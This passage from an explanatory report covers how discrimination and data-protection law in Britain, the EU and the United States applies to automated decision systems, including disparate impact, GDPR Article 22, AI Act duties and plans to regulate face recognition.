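If the law does not ban the use, the assessor must consider whether a measured disparity is unlawful. In Britain and the EU, an operator generally cannot justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age. It can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

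A proxy can amount to direct discrimination if it matches the protected characteristic exactly. In 1990 Britain's highest court heard a case about a council that let people of pension age swim free. Women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council had no wish to disadvantage men, but the court ruled that using pension age as the test was direct sex discrimination. Most proxies, such as postcodes, match imperfectly and lead to claims of indirect discrimination.

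A British claimant who alleges indirect discrimination has to show that the operator applied the rule to everyone, that it put the claimant's group at a particular disadvantage, and that it put the claimant at that disadvantage too. The operator then has to justify the rule. The claimant does not need to explain why the disadvantage arises. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2017 in a case about a Home Office promotion test. Ethnic minority candidates passed the test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling should help people challenge a model whose inputs are secret, provided they can obtain the results for each group.

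Secrecy can also count against an operator. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if workers could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory.

A company can break discrimination law even if its software treats everyone identically. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose software lowered riders' priority for shifts if they missed a booked session, whether they were ill, on strike or simply didn't turn up. Deliveroo could have fixed this by recording the reasons for absence.

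To justify the British advances model, for example, DWP could argue that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim and that a day's delay is proportionate. That argument is fairly strong for non-UK nationals, since the model's flags on them were correct almost as often as its flags on UK nationals. It is much weaker for people aged 66 and over, whom the model flagged far more often and much less accurately than younger claimants. A court would also consider whether DWP could have prevented as much fraud with a smaller disparity.

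### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

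The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many Black workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A claim proceeds in three steps:

1. The worker identifies a practice and shows that it causes a substantial disparity.
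2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact.

Suppose hiring software rejects people with a two-year gap in employment, and this excludes more women than men. The employer would have to show that such gaps predict poor work. If the employer showed this, applicants could still point to a skills test that predicted performance equally well and excluded fewer women.

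The four-fifths rule applies at the first step. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough guide to which hiring disparities deserved their attention. If software passes 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the women's pass rate is 84% of the men's, which meets the rule. But chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, and a court could accept the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

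An employer that finds a disparity cannot correct it by setting a separate threshold for each group, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Changing the inputs or the target for everyone is legally safer.

#### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The effect varies by field.

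| Field | What federal agencies did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The employment regulator told staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025 | Workers can still sue under the statute |
| Housing | The housing department moved in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact rules | The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the housing statute in 2015 |
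| Credit | The consumer finance regulator moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules | The Supreme Court has never settled whether the credit statute allows such claims; some state laws do |
| Federal funding | The Justice Department repealed its rules for bodies that receive its grants in December 2025 | Private parties have been unable to enforce such rules since a 2001 ruling |

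The retreat therefore matters most for grants and credit, where the statutes give people less to rely on. In employment and housing, people can still sue, but they have to find a lawyer and obtain the data without a federal investigator, which can be slow, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Supporters of the order argue that unequal results do not prove unfair treatment, and that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to choose people by race. They can cite New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who did well. Justice Scalia wrote that disparate impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales".

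Opponents answer that the doctrine already allows a disparity if the employer can justify the practice. They add that intent is the wrong test for a trained model, which can pick up a proxy without anyone intending it. Their argument is stronger for automated systems, because without the disparate impact doctrine, an operator that leaves race out of its inputs and never tests the results faces little legal risk, however poor its reasons for using the model. The supporters still have a valid concern, since proving that a practice is necessary can be expensive for a small firm.

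States have continued to bring cases. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

### What a person can demand

Someone whom an automated system has refused or penalised may want a human decision and an explanation more than a discrimination claim. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law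 that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

Operators can try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency said it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A European tenant refused in the way Mary Louis was might therefore have a claim against the scoring company too.

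A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

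These rights are most useful to people who know that software was involved. They may not apply when software flags a case but an official exercises real judgment in deciding it, because the decision is then not solely automated. A separate directive covers police decisions.

Britain has loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026, organisations can make such decisions on most legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. The government wanted to make useful automation easier, but people now more often have to object after a decision is made, where the older rule might have prevented it.

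The United States has no general equivalent, but lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. A landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report.

### What operators must test or publish

#### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act classes many systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Suppliers will have to examine the training data for bias, test and state each system's accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Operators will have to assign trained staff and monitor the system. Public bodies will also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. For many uses of face recognition to identify people, two competent staff will have to confirm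 a match before anyone acts on it, as in the Foodstuffs trial.

None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start for most stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, systems already in service before those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore buy a model in 2026 and run it for nearly four years before the duties apply.

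The amendment did make testing easier in one way. It widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Operators often say that privacy law stops them from collecting ethnicity or disability data, and the change weakens that excuse.

Some systems may remain outside the high-risk list. The European Commission consulted 547 organisations and individuals in 2025, and about a fifth suggested changes to the list. Some thought tenant screening was not clearly covered, and others wanted the list to mention social housing and welfare explicitly or to add debt collection. The Commission promised guidance and further monitoring but made none of these changes. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable only if somebody collects that evidence, and tenants seldom know which score caused a refusal.

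#### American state laws

New York City's audit law covers only hiring and promotion. State laws vary more widely:

- Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using postcodes as a proxy for them. Employers must tell workers and applicants that they use AI for such decisions, but the law does not require an audit.
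- California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep automated decision records for four years. They also make the quality of an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. Separate privacy rules give larger businesses until 1 January 2027 to offer notice, an explanation and, in many cases, a way to opt out of important automated decisions.
- Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. In that version, developers and operators had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and operators had to assess their systems every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have repeatedly reopened its terms, so an operator there should work from the current text.

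California's approach to testing is sensible because looking for problems helps an employer in court. But the federal government may challenge such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules.

#### Britain's equality duty and the face recognition plan

British public bodies must consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, after Ed Bridges complained that the force had scanned his face in Cardiff. The judges ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the supplier's refusal to reveal its training data did not excuse this. They also found that the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to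 use the cameras.

The ruling requires a public body to investigate bias, but it sets no particular test or pass mark. Organisations must also assess the risks of intrusive data processing before they begin it, though they generally don't have to publish the assessment.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law on biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) would cover police and other public bodies, and merge existing oversight roles into one new watchdog. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Shops and other businesses would get a separate legal code.

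Police could use face recognition only when they believed that wanted people might be in the area. That condition may not restrict them much, because a large railway station would nearly always meet it. In the laboratory test, the Home Office's new software for searching custody photographs was free of errors only within one range of thresholds, though the department calls it "highly accurate and without bias". A useful testing rule would therefore have to specify the threshold, the size of the watchlist and a sample large enough to detect a gap between groups.

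William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open, including what "necessity and proportionality" will mean, who will judge whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also asked how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. Enforcement matters because a chain of shops can put someone on a watchlist without a conviction, and that person has no police complaints process to use.

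Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues for prohibiting face recognition in most cases. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that police and companies are expanding their use of the technology without any specific legislation. The ICO, the data protection regulator, supports responsible police use but wants data protection law to remain central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). Page's *Two Cameras, Two Rules* argues that police and private operators should follow the same standards in public spaces. That makes sense for accuracy and watchlist rules, since a wrong match is equally wrong in a shop, though only the police can arrest someone.

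The government intends to put the plan in a Police Reform Bill. Until Parliament passes the bill, police forces work under existing equality, human rights and data protection law.

### Lawful systems that still wrong people

Suppose a benefits office scores a million claimants and flags 20,000, of whom 12,000 are honest. The error rates are the same for every group. A clerk looks at each flag and suspends payments for three weeks while the claimant finds documents. The office has tested the model, declared its accuracy, trained the clerks and kept full records.

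The 12,000 honest people have no obvious discrimination claim, because the system treats all groups equally badly. Article 22 of the GDPR may not help them, because a clerk made each decision. The AI Act's high-risk duties require an appropriate level of accuracy but set no maximum number of false positives. The office could meet all these duties and still leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent.

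Some legal duties may not apply to systems built on simple rules. The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Ordinary benefits law stopped that scheme, because it required the government to prove that a person owed the money.

Sometimes the law itself causes much of the harm. A Dutch official who reclaimed a family's whole childcare allowance over a small error was following the law as the country's highest administrative court then interpreted it.
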